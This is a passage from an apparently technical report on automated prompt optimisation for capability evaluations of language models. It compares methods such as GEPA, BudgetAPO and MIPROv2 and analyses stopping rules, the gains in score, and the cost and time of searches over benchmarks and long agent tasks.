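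GEPA's scores on GPT-OSS-20B barely changed between 100 and 300 calls, then rose by more than four points at 350. The initial validation takes 300 calls, so 350 was the first budget in the experiment that covered it and left some calls for the search. Someone who had tried only 100, 200 and 300 calls would have seen a plateau and wrongly concluded that the method didn't work on this model. A patience rule should therefore start counting after the initial validation, and the budget should cover that step plus enough rounds to give the search a reasonable chance of finding an improvement.

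On Gemma, GEPA kept improving and by 1,000 calls had overtaken BudgetAPO, which used 250. Its 0.3-point lead is too small to mean much. GEPA's seed-return rate on Gemma fell from 71% at 250 calls to 5% at 1,000. At the GPT-6.1 Sol prices used earlier, the 750 extra calls would cost about $1.60 with short answers and $61 with long reasoning, so a small-budget method saves much more on reasoning models.

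These results come from tests on models with at most 120 billion parameters, with answers limited to 2,048 tokens and a seed prompt that gave no information about the task. A frontier model that reasons at length may level off earlier or later than these did.

### Stopping rules for the evaluation itself

After the search selects a prompt, the evaluator still has to measure the model with it, often by running each question several times. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has built optstop, a tool that determines when such a measurement is good enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the tool's two rules.

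The first is a precision rule. After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the model's true score with a given probability, by default 97%. It stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. The second is a stabilisation rule, for cases where reaching that width would take too many runs. It stops when the interval is barely narrowing. To avoid stopping at a brief pause, optstop waits until it has at least four estimates of how fast the interval is shrinking, and carries on if the shrinking seems to be speeding up.

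Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question, or about 2,000 runs. The evaluations ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. With right-or-wrong marking, the savings ranged from 59% to 84%. A 59% saving is nearly 1,200 runs, which would almost offset the 1,280-call search in the earlier worked example.

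An evaluation with fewer questions or fewer attempts would save less. The credible intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation, intervals that should have contained the true score 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

Optstop can't replace a patience rule, because it can establish that one prompt scores between 40% and 45%, but not whether another would score 60%. An evaluator could still borrow Pilditch's testing method by running a few searches to the end, then checking which prompt each level of patience would have returned and how many calls it would have saved.

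AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a post introducing the tool, identifies rare successes as the greatest danger of stopping early. In a test of dangerous capabilities, one success in a hundred attempts can be the most important result. But a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 61% chance of failing 50 times in a row, and a long run of failures looks like a precise score of zero. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. With the usual target of five points, the interval has to shrink to one point. None of the nine main tests triggered this safeguard, because even the lowest-scoring model succeeded about 5% of the time, but Pilditch tested it separately.

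Prompt searches need similar protection, but BudgetAPO's formula reduces testing when the seed prompt always fails. If the seed prompt fails on all of the first 16 examples, the measured $\sigma$ is zero and the search uses the minimum of ten examples per prompt. Suppose the seed prompt never succeeds and every rewrite would raise the success rate to 2%. Three rounds with two candidates each make 60 attempts, and there is a 30% chance that all 60 fail. With a patience of 3, the search would then stop and return the seed prompt, and the evaluator might conclude that the model can't do the task.

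More patience and more examples both reduce this risk, but they are expensive when each attempt is long. Partial credit may be better where the task allows it. Pilditch recommends graded scores over pass or fail because each attempt provides more information, and stopping early saved 95% of the runs on average in the settings with continuous scores. In a prompt search, a grader that counts the steps the model completes could detect an improvement before the model has ever finished the task.

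## How much extra capability does the search reveal?

A search is only worth paying for if it finds a better prompt than an evaluator could have written by hand. On short questions, the improvement is usually small. Optimised prompts often score five or more points higher than a bare instruction. The gain is often a point or less over a fixed prompt that already asks the model to reason step by step, though there are some large exceptions.

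### How much chain-of-thought achieves without a search

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, a paper from Stanford University, provides the most direct evidence. It connects DSPy to HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a framework that runs many benchmarks and publishes leaderboards, and tests six models on seven benchmarks, three general and four medical.

Each model answered every benchmark with five kinds of prompt. The first was HELM's standard prompt, which doesn't ask for reasoning. The second put the same instruction into DSPy's template, and the third added chain-of-thought. The last two came from the optimisers MIPROv2 and BFRS. BFRS keeps the instruction unchanged and tries random sets of up to three worked examples, which it collects from the model's successful attempts.

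Models scored 6 points higher on average with their best prompts than with HELM's. Nearly all of that gain came from chain-of-thought. The average score was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the plain template, 66.2% with chain-of-thought and 66.3% with the optimisers. The table shows each model's average over the seven benchmarks.

| Model | HELM's prompt | Chain-of-thought | Better optimiser | Optimiser's gain over chain-of-thought |
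|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 0.2 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% | 1.4 |

Even these small gains overstate the benefit of the search, because the table shows the result for whichever optimiser scored better on the test. The only reasoning model, o3 Mini, scored highest with the plain template, at 73.2%.

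Both optimisers' prompts also asked for reasoning, so the researchers checked how much the reasoning contributed. On MedCalc-Bench, where the model calculates medical values from patient notes, they removed the reasoning step and kept the optimised instructions and examples. GPT-4o averaged 26.8% across three prompts with reasoning and 19.9% across three matching prompts without it. Qwen3 4B averaged 21.7% with reasoning and 8.7% without it.

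Some searches did much better than the average. The researchers also ran GEPA on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects. GPT-4o scored 73.2% with GEPA's prompt and 67.6% with chain-of-thought, a gain of 5.6 points. GEPA also improved o3 Mini's score by 1.4 points, but the other four models did worse with it. Qwen3 4B scored 55.1% with GEPA's prompt and 66.2% with chain-of-thought. Averaged over all six models, GEPA's prompts scored 2.6 points below chain-of-thought.

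Qwen3 4B gained more on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output. It scored 65.4% with the plain template, 75.3% with chain-of-thought, 78.4% with GEPA and 78.8% with MIPROv2. Search therefore added at most 3.5 points to the chain-of-thought score.

A search can also lower a model's score. With MIPROv2's prompt, Llama 3.3 scored 56.5% on MMLU-Pro, 12 points lower than with chain-of-thought and 8 lower than with HELM's original prompt. The optimisers had only 35 validation examples for that benchmark. The researchers ran each search once, so a second run might not have reproduced this loss or the gain for GPT-4o.

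When each model used its best prompt, the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed o3 Mini by 13 points under HELM's prompt (21.0% to 34.0%) but led slightly when each used its best prompt (35.3% to 34.7%). Claude also overtook o3 Mini on MMLU-Pro, and GPT-4o overtook Gemini on GSM8K. All three reversals also appear when every model uses chain-of-thought, so an evaluator could have found them without a search.

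### The case for optimising before choosing a model

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, argue that anyone choosing a model for an application should first optimise the prompt for every model under consideration. The researchers work at Stanford and at SAP, a business software company. Their argument starts from how companies use models. A company that adopts a model will adjust the prompt to suit it, so a test under one shared prompt measures a combination that the company may never use. If $S(M,P)$ is the score of model $M$ with prompt $P$, a standard benchmark with the fixed prompt $P_0$ selects

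$$\arg\max_M S(M,P_0), \quad\text{but the company wants}\quad \arg\max_M \max_P S(M,P).$$

The two answers differ if the best model happens to suit $P_0$ badly. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities also wants to know $\max_P S(M,P)$.

Sadjoli and colleagues tested five unnamed models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five of SAP's own datasets. They used TextGrad on all eight. In TextGrad, the optimiser model writes a criticism of the results and uses it to rewrite the instructions. On the public benchmarks they also used MIPRO, which chooses worked examples as well.

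They compared the models' rankings before and after optimisation with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Five models form ten pairs. If there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by ten. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Tau averaged 0.36 with MIPRO and 0.23 with TextGrad, which means that roughly four pairs in ten reversed with TextGrad.

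Many of those changes could be noise. Sadjoli and colleagues didn't repeat any search, and some of the test sets were very small. The test set for SAP's questions about product documentation had 61 items, and four of the five models started within about four points of each other, so two or three answers could reorder them. The dataset for database queries had only 56 examples, and the researchers tested on all of them, although the search had already used most of them for training and validation. The experiment also needed a control to show how often the rankings would have changed if the researchers had written a different fixed prompt.

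The large gains are harder to dismiss, and the example answers show where some of them came from. One GSM8K question asked how many trees Tom has left after ten years of planting and felling. The model correctly calculated 91, but its last sentence said that Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years. The automatic grader takes the last number as the answer, so it read 10 and marked the response wrong. TextGrad's prompt told the model to put the final answer prominently at the end, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 81.3% to 93.0%. The original prompt already asked for step-by-step working, so this gain could not have come from adding chain-of-thought. But someone who read a few of the failed answers could have fixed the prompt or the grader in minutes.

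Formatting also affected the biggest improvement in the study, where one model's score for extracting data from delivery notes rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. In the example the researchers print, the model had marked fields as empty that should have had values. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, another model's score rose from 66.4% to 96.8%, while the other four models lost a quarter of a point on average. The improved model reached 97.4% with a few randomly chosen worked examples and no search. When MIPRO then chose the instructions and examples, the model's score fell to 85.4%.

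In another failure, the optimiser misjudged the subject model. MIPRO wrote a prompt for MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, that didn't label its worked examples as examples. The subject model usually answered all of them before reaching the real question. The grader took the first answer it found, so it marked most of the responses wrong.

The argument for matching prompts to models is sound, but these results don't show that the matching requires a search. An evaluator could probably get much of the same improvement by giving every model a chain-of-thought prompt, adding a few worked examples and checking the failures for formatting errors.

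### Smaller gains on larger models

Larger models may benefit less because they already understand a rough instruction well enough. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, tested three search methods on DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks were sorting film reviews and news stories, summarising chats and simplifying sentences. The average improvement on each task ranged from 0.8% to 2.8% of the starting score.

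The researchers then ran EvoPrompt on models of different sizes. On SST-5, a test of grading film reviews on a five-point scale, the score improved by 12% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 5.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B, and 1.1% for DeepSeek V3. The last figure is a rise from 56.0% to 56.6%, or three more reviews graded correctly out of 500.

The wording of the prompts may explain this. The seed prompt for the news task was an instruction to identify the category of "the text", and the optimised versions referred to a "news article" instead. A small model may need that hint, while a large one can recognise a news article without it. Most of the other changes swapped one word for a synonym.

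This is good evidence that rewording an instruction does little for a large model on a familiar task, but weaker evidence about searches that add information. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), the playbook method ACE raised GPT-4.1 from 55.4% to 66.6% on HotpotQA, from 54.1% to 61.6% on LiveBench-Math and from 71.1% to 85.5% on the financial calculations in Formula. GPT-4.1 was a large commercial model, but it had no advance information about each benchmark's grading criteria or its own common mistakes. These gains are measured against the initial prompt, so a careful person might have got some of them by hand.

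Added text doesn't always help either. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compares different optimisers' edits with the resulting scores. Edits that made a prompt more complicated tended to be associated with lower scores on maths and on questions that require combining several facts. Edits that added instructions to work step by step were associated with higher scores on logical and sequential tasks. The analysis is observational, so the edits may not have caused the differences, but the findings fit the pattern in the Stanford results.

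### Worked examples instead of a search

Anyone running a prompt search has sample tasks with answers, and could instead put some of them directly into the prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared these two uses of the same examples. It tested GPT-4o-mini on six datasets covering maths, logic, common sense and facts, with 200 test questions each. The table shows each technique's average score with 100, 200 or 300 examples.

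| Technique | 100 examples | 200 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only (uses no examples) | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| All the examples in every prompt | 76.9% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| The five most similar examples for each question | 75.8% | 77.3% | 78.3% |
| Automated prompt optimisation | 74.1% | 74.3% | 74.0% |

The search did slightly worse on average than the instruction it started from. Retrieving five similar examples did best. This method needs no search over prompts, but it needs software to find the examples.

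The comparison put the optimiser at a disadvantage because the researchers gave it only three rounds and told it to preserve the output format. In their starting prompts, they asked for only the answer, so the optimiser had little room to add chain-of-thought, the change that helped most in the Stanford study. Krazius and colleagues didn't test chain-of-thought separately.

They also found no significant difference between the best and second-best set-ups on any dataset they could test. The two set-ups were often versions of the same technique, such as 200 and 300 examples, so we can't tell from this result whether examples work better than optimisation.

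*Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) found similar results with small models. The task is to send each question to the right specialist system and reject questions that belong to none. Worked examples gave the best score for four of seven models. They raised Qwen3.5 9B's score from 94.6 to 95.7, while GEPA raised it to 95.6. The gap was wider for Gemma 4 E2B, which scored 94.2 with worked examples and 89.9 with GEPA. But worked examples lowered Qwen3.5 2B's score from 90.6 to 70.4.

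### Current reasoning models

Most of the studies above used models that don't reason at length unless asked. Today's leading models reason at length without being asked, which changes what a prompt can add. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reason even when the prompt asks only for the answer.

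The researchers tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, on competition maths with its reasoning mode switched off. Although the prompt asked for no working, the model wrote long answers to 79% of the questions, and chain-of-thought added only 2.7 points over those answers. The researchers then forced direct answers by writing the opening of each reply themselves and stopping the model within 16 tokens. Chain-of-thought added 16.0 points over the forced answers. The first comparison showed a much smaller gain because the model was already doing most of the reasoning unprompted.

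A search has less to find when a model already reasons without being prompted to. An optimiser that adds "work step by step" to a bare prompt may produce a large gain on an older model but almost none on a current one. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow users to switch reasoning off.

Chess puzzles provide a wider test of recent models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared six optimisers on eight models, with three runs for each combination that worked. The seed prompt was a single sentence asking for the best move. The test had 559 puzzles, and a model solved a puzzle only if it got every move right. The table gives average scores, with the best optimiser for each model.

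| Model | Tokens written per move | Seed prompt | Best optimiser | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8% | 5.9% (SIMBA) | 0.1 |
| Jev 1.13 | – | 7.3% | 9.3% (GEPA) | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5% | 10.4% (GEPA) | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6% | 12.3% (GEPA) | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5% | 16.3% (GEPA) | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3% | 33.9% (SIMBA) | 7.6 |
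| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7% | none beat the seed | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 31.9% | 32.7% (SIMBA) | 0.8 |

SIMBA compares a model's successful and failed attempts, then adds rules or worked examples. Jev 1.13 picks from a list of legal moves and writes no text.

Neither of the two models that reasoned at length improved significantly. Four of the others did, but only Flash Lite gained more than about two points. The gain didn't simply follow the strength of the model, since the weakest model, GPT-4o Mini, hardly improved. In 21 of the 141 runs, the optimiser returned the seed prompt.

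Worked examples lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%. The examples showed a position and the right move without reasoning, which may have led the model to think less before answering. Ariel and colleagues saw a similar effect on GSM8K. When they added five solved questions that showed only the final answers, the share of long replies across their models fell from 44% to 4%, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. An optimiser that relies on examples could therefore cause under-elicitation, although full validation should catch a drop as large as Luna's.

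Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, looked for gains on qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model, and on GPT-6. They suggest checking what limits a model's score before paying for a search. A better prompt might help if the model misunderstands the task or the required format, but it won't help much if the model lacks the necessary knowledge or hits a cap on answer length.

The results with qwen3.8-flash mostly fit this account. On competition maths, the model already solved all 60 problems, so a better prompt could not raise its score. On 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, five prompting methods all scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA went through 28 rounds without accepting a new prompt. On a financial analysis task, GEPA changed the score by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

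With GPT-6, however, GEPA raised the score on the same financial task from 0.70 to 0.84. Part of the new prompt repeated the grader's scoring rules, which the optimiser had inferred from the feedback. When Yang and Li removed that part, the score fell to 0.81. The remaining gain of about 0.105 came from clearer instructions on things like accounting terms and the order of calculations. So a search can still find a large improvement on a recent frontier model when the seed prompt leaves out some of the task's conventions.

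The experiment was small, with 20 questions in most of the tests and a budget of only eight for the standard search. Twenty questions are too few to rule out a gain of several points, so the null results on the business tasks are weaker evidence than the one on GPQA. Yang and Li also give GEPA's score on the financial task as 0.89 in one place and 0.84 in another.

Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, compared GEPA with a carefully written chain-of-thought prompt, which is the comparison that matters most to an evaluator. They optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 on GPQA and on algebra proofs that a computer checks. GEPA's prompt scored 100% on algebra and 94.4% on GPQA, compared with 97.2% and 91.7% for the hand-written one. These percentages fit test sets of 36 questions, which would make GEPA's lead one question on each. A simpler hand-written prompt scored 86.1% on algebra,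 five proofs fewer than GEPA.

The careful algebra prompt took expertise to write. It recommended particular proof techniques and explained what to do if a statement turned out to be false. An evaluator without that expertise might gain more from a search than these one-question leads suggest, because the optimiser can learn such details from failed attempts. In Pandey and colleagues' algebra search, GEPA's later prompts named specific theorems and warned about common formatting mistakes.

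### Cost per point gained

For short questions, an evaluator should expect a search to add zero to two points to a good fixed prompt. BudgetAPO's average gain was larger, at 4.5 points, but its seed prompt contained no information about the task. A gain of five or more points is possible, mainly when the task has rules that the fixed prompt doesn't explain.

The cost per point depends on the price of the search, the extra text in every later call and the prompt chosen for comparison:

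$$\text{cost per point} = \frac{C_{\text{search}} + N\,\Delta p\,\alpha}{s_{\text{optimised}} - s_{\text{fixed}}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of calls in the final evaluation, $\Delta p$ is the number of tokens the optimised prompt adds to each call, and $\alpha$ is the price of an input token. The scores $s$ are in percentage points.

GPT-4o with BFRS on MMLU-Pro makes a useful example. The optimised prompt scored 71.1%, compared with 67.6% for chain-of-thought. The most expensive search by the Stanford researchers cost less than $10, so $10 is an upper limit on $C_{\text{search}}$. BFRS prompts were on average 1,741 tokens longer than HELM's, and chain-of-thought prompts were 164 tokens longer, a difference of 1,577 tokens. At $2 per million input tokens, the price of GPT-6.1 Sol in the earlier examples, that adds $3.15 to a test of 1,000 questions. The cost per point is then at most

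$$\frac{\$10 + \$3.15}{71.1 - 67.6} = \$3.76.$$

Compared with HELM's original prompt, which scored 62.2%, the same search gained 8.9 points at about $1.50 per point. The cost per point is lower here because the gain includes an improvement that adding a sentence about reasoning to the prompt provides almost for free.

This was one of the better cases. On average across all the models and benchmarks, BFRS beat chain-of-thought by about a third of a point. If the costs were the same, each point gained would cost about $40.

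The chess experiments gave similar results for newer models. The whole study cost around $800, or about $5.70 per run including the tests. The average gain over all combinations of model and optimiser was half a point, so each point cost about $11. That gain came from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and without that model the average search lowered the score slightly.

Long reasoning makes each point more expensive. The long-reasoning search described earlier cost $107 with GPT-6.1 Sol, so a five-point gain would cost about $21 per point, and a one-point gain would cost the full $107.

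Confirming a small gain can take more model calls than finding it. Suppose two prompts give different results on 10% of questions, and one is truly one percentage point more accurate. The measured difference has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.10/n}$ for $n$ questions, so a one-point gain equals two standard errors only at about 4,000 questions. Running both prompts on all of them would take 8,000 calls, more than six times as many as the search.

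## What does the search cost across a benchmark suite or long agent tasks?

An evaluator who tests several models on several benchmarks may need a separate prompt search for every combination. For short questions, the total is only a few hundred dollars. On agent tasks, each subject-model call is a whole attempt at a task, so a single search can cost thousands of dollars and take days.

### One search for every model and benchmark

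The Stanford researchers who connected DSPy to HELM tested six models on seven benchmarks, or 42 combinations. None of their searches cost more than $10, so running one optimiser on every combination costs at most $420, and running two at most $840. Long reasoning raises the total much more than a second optimiser does. With GPT-6.1 Sol in both roles and the token counts from the earlier worked example, 42 searches would cost about $170 with short answers and $4,500 with long reasoning.

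The longer prompts add to the cost of every later evaluation. Prompts optimised with BFRS are on average 1,741 tokens longer than the standard ones, so if each benchmark has 1,000 questions, each run of the suite would use 73 million more input tokens. At $2 per million tokens, that adds $146 per run, and by the third run the extra tokens would have cost more than the searches. Prompt caching with a 90% discount would reduce the added cost to about $15 per run, plus storage.

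### Can one prompt serve several tasks?

Optimising a prompt on one benchmark and reusing it on the rest avoids most of the searches, but in a test by Liu and colleagues it lost most of the gain in score. They ran BudgetAPO on five tasks, with GPT-OSS-20B as the subject model and 250 calls per search. On average, an optimised prompt raised the score by 7.1 points on the task it was written for and lowered it by 0.3 points on the other four. Using one of these prompts for all five tasks would therefore gain about 1.2 points per task on average, compared with 7.1 for five separate searches.

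The reason is probably that each prompt is tailored to one benchmark's answer format. A HotpotQA prompt that BudgetAPO wrote for another model, Gemma, instructs it to copy the shortest possible answer from the supplied text and to write no reasoning. That suits HotpotQA's grader but would probably sharply lower the model's score in mathematics. The SuperGPQA prompt requires worked steps and then a single letter from A to J, which is useless for a programming task.

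Related tasks may be an exception. Liu and colleagues report shared gains of 19 and 12 points on CollIE and IFBench, which both test whether a model follows exact rules about its output. An evaluator with several benchmarks of the same kind could try one search for the whole group and check the prompt on each. Sharing a search is worthwhile mainly when the model reasons at length, because a 250-call search then costs about $21 at GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, compared with about $1 when answers are short.

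### What one agent attempt costs

An agent repeatedly runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each step is a new request to the model that contains much of the history so far. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. That is about $1.84 per attempt, nearly 900 times the cost of the short-answer call in the earlier example.

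Costs differ widely between benchmarks. Running ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while Online Mind2Web, where the agent has to use real websites, cost over $450. Kapoor and colleagues left out Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the leaderboard's costs by task. The median cost per task ranges from $0.18 for competitive programming to $3.26 for fixing bugs in real software, and the most expensive configuration cost $32 per task.

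Tests of dangerous capabilities can cost more, because the agent needs more tokens or steps. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports an average of around $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. Irregular limited its agents to 1,000 steps instead. It paid under $1 per attempt on easier tasks, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few.

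The next table multiplies these figures by 250, the number of calls in BudgetAPO's main experiment.

| Attempt | Cost per attempt | 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming (USACO), median | $0.18 | $45 |
| Airline customer service (TAU-bench), median | $0.44 | $110 |
| Average over the whole leaderboard | $1.84 | $460 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), median | $3.26 | $815 |
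| AISI cyber task, average | $10 | $2,500 |
| Irregular's medium and most hard tasks, upper end | $20 | $5,000 |
| Fixing software bugs with Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning | $32 | $8,000 |
| AISI cyber task, maximum | under $60 | under $15,000 |

Most of these are 2025 prices, and prices for a given model can fall quickly. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release. But newer models also take on longer tasks. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post from AISI, reports that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. Even if every token were cached input at $0.20 per million, an attempt that used a billion tokens would cost $200, and 250 such attempts would cost $50,000.

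### How the search compares with the evaluation

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave each model five attempts at each task. With 50 tasks, that makes 250 attempts per model, which would cost $2,500 at $10 per attempt. A 250-call search on similar tasks would double the cost to $5,000.

The search costs even more relative to the evaluation if the evaluator runs each task only once, which is common because of the expense. At the median prices for seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks, one pass through all of them costs about $790 per model, while seven searches of 250 attempts each would cost about $2,040. For six models, the searches would cost roughly $12,200, on top of $4,700 for the evaluation. The same number of searches on short questions costs at most $420.

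Writing the new prompts adds little to this cost. Suppose the optimiser reads three transcripts of 130,000 tokens each before every rewrite. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price, reading them costs $0.78 per rewrite, or less than $10 for 11 rewrites. Fitting the transcripts into the optimiser's input is a bigger problem. The smallest input limit among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens, so the evaluator would have to shorten or summarise the transcripts, which might leave out an important mistake.

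A longer prompt costs more with agents because each request includes it again. Over 100 steps, 1,741 extra tokens become 174,100, which adds $0.35 per attempt at $2 per million tokens, or about $0.03 with caching. The uncached cost is small next to a $10 attempt, but it would triple the price of the cheapest programming tasks.

### The shortest possible agent search

Adding machines shortens a search only up to a point, because some steps can't start until earlier ones finish. With ten tasks per prompt, BudgetAPO's 250 calls allow 11 rounds. Measuring the noise and scoring the seed prompt add two steps, for a total of 13 that must run in sequence. With 25 tasks per prompt, there are only four rounds, or six steps in total. Each step takes at least as long as one attempt, even when its attempts run in parallel.

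There are few good figures for how long an attempt takes. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of machines in parallel and warn that rate limits may have distorted their timings. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the length of tasks models can complete, gives no exact times because they vary with the provider and set-up, but it reports that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on tasks they complete. If "several" means four, an agent would take two hours on a task that takes an expert eight.

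| Length of one attempt | 10 tasks per prompt (13 steps) | 25 tasks per prompt (6 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6.5 hours | 3 hours |
| 2 hours | 26 hours | 12 hours |
| 8 hours | 4.3 days | 2 days |
| 24 hours | 13 days | 6 days |

These times leave out the rewriting, which takes minutes. They also assume that all attempts take equally long, although the slowest attempt in a step is often a failed one that ran until it hit the token or time limit.

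Unlike the search steps, the 250 attempts in the final evaluation don't depend on one another, so with enough machines they can all start at once and finish in the time of one. So while the search doubles the cost, it makes the shortest possible total time 7 to 14 times as long. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious runs. The same infrastructure has many more chances to break during a search of 6 or 13 steps.

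### Too few tasks to search on

A search needs tasks that the final test doesn't use, and agent benchmarks have few to spare. The leaderboard benchmarks in Ndzomga's table contain 45 to 307 tasks. The longest tasks, which matter most for judging autonomy, are the rarest. METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. AISI bases its longer time-horizon estimates on six such tasks.

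The International Network recommends keeping 20–30% of the data for the final score. That would leave six to nine of METR's 31 long tasks for the test. With eight tasks, a success rate near 50% and one attempt per task, the score has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Extra attempts at each task help only to a limited extent, because a given model always succeeds or always fails on many tasks. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

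Tasks that always fail tell the search nothing about which prompt is better. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, the information that one attempt gives about its ability is proportional to

$$I = p(1-p).$$

This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.02 at $p=0.02$, so an attempt at the harder task is worth less than a tenth as much. Demonstrations for MIPROv2 also become expensive to collect. At a 2% success rate, four successful transcripts take 200 attempts on average, or $2,000 at $10 each, before the search has compared any prompts.

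Ndzomga uses the same formula to make agent benchmarks cheaper. The method keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved 30–70% of the time, which removes 44–70% of the tasks. The remaining tasks still rank agents in nearly the right order but predict their scores much less accurately. That may be acceptable inside a search, where the program only has to pick the better prompt, as long as the final test uses the full range of tasks. However, the agents in that study differed in model and scaffold, so ranking them was probably easier than ranking two prompts a few points apart. The method also fails when few tasks are of medium difficulty, as in SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark that had only four.

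Some agent tasks allow partial credit. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, has 32 milestones, so a search could detect that a new prompt gets the agent to the ninth milestone instead of the fifth. But it is a single task, so tuning a prompt on it leaves no similar task for testing that prompt.

### When an expert has to grade

Software can check whether a program passes its tests, but a person has to grade some results. The Decoder reports that METR, in a 2026 comparison of people and agents, assumed that skilled engineering work costs $150 an hour. If an expert at that rate spent 15 minutes on each attempt, grading 250 attempts would take 62.5 hours and cost about $9,400, nearly four times the cost of running the attempts at $10 each. With 20 attempts per round, each rewrite would also have to wait for five hours of grading.

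A language model can grade many written answers instead. McFadyen and colleagues did this for medical conversations, using scoring rules that doctors wrote. The doctors' work then doesn't grow with the number of answers graded, which makes a search much more practical.

### Searching with nothing but a score

GEPA and BudgetAPO need to read individual failures. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReElicit, which uses only one overall score for each prompt. The Meta researchers had in mind measures such as user satisfaction, which can't always be traced to single conversations. An evaluator might also want to optimise from overall scores alone when tasks are secret or transcripts are too long for the optimiser to read.

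ReElicit starts with five prompts and their scores. The optimiser model proposes a few features that might explain the differences, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer format, and rates every prompt on each feature from 0 to 1. These ratings make each prompt a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the score at untested points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program picks five points that look promising or informative, and the optimiser writes a prompt to match each one. After the new prompts have been tested, the optimiser reconsiders the features and the process repeats.

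On ten tasks covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning, ReElicit had the best overall results among five methods that saw only scores. Each search used 30 evaluations, in six batches of five. Each evaluation tested a prompt on 250 or 500 questions, so a search made 7,500 or 15,000 subject-model calls, which makes it less affordable for agents than the figure of 30 suggests.

With a benchmark of 50 agent tasks, 30 evaluations would take 1,500 attempts and cost $15,000 at $10 per attempt. Spreading 250 attempts over 30 prompts would give each prompt about eight, and a score from eight attempts can easily be wrong by 18 points. The one clear advantage for agents is time, because six batches need only six sequential steps. Lin and colleagues tested ReElicit on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and not on agents, so its value for agents is a guess.

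### Fulcrum's gains from a prompt and a handoff

A large improvement doesn't always need a search. In Fulcrum's June 2026 case study, *Agents are under-elicited*, instructions and scaffold changes designed by people raised an agent's average score from 0.47 to 0.85. The agent's task was itself a kind of prompt optimisation. It wrote prompts for a smaller model that generates poems, and a judge model with hidden preferences scored the poems. The agent could request up to 10,000 of these scores, called labels, to infer the judge's preferences.

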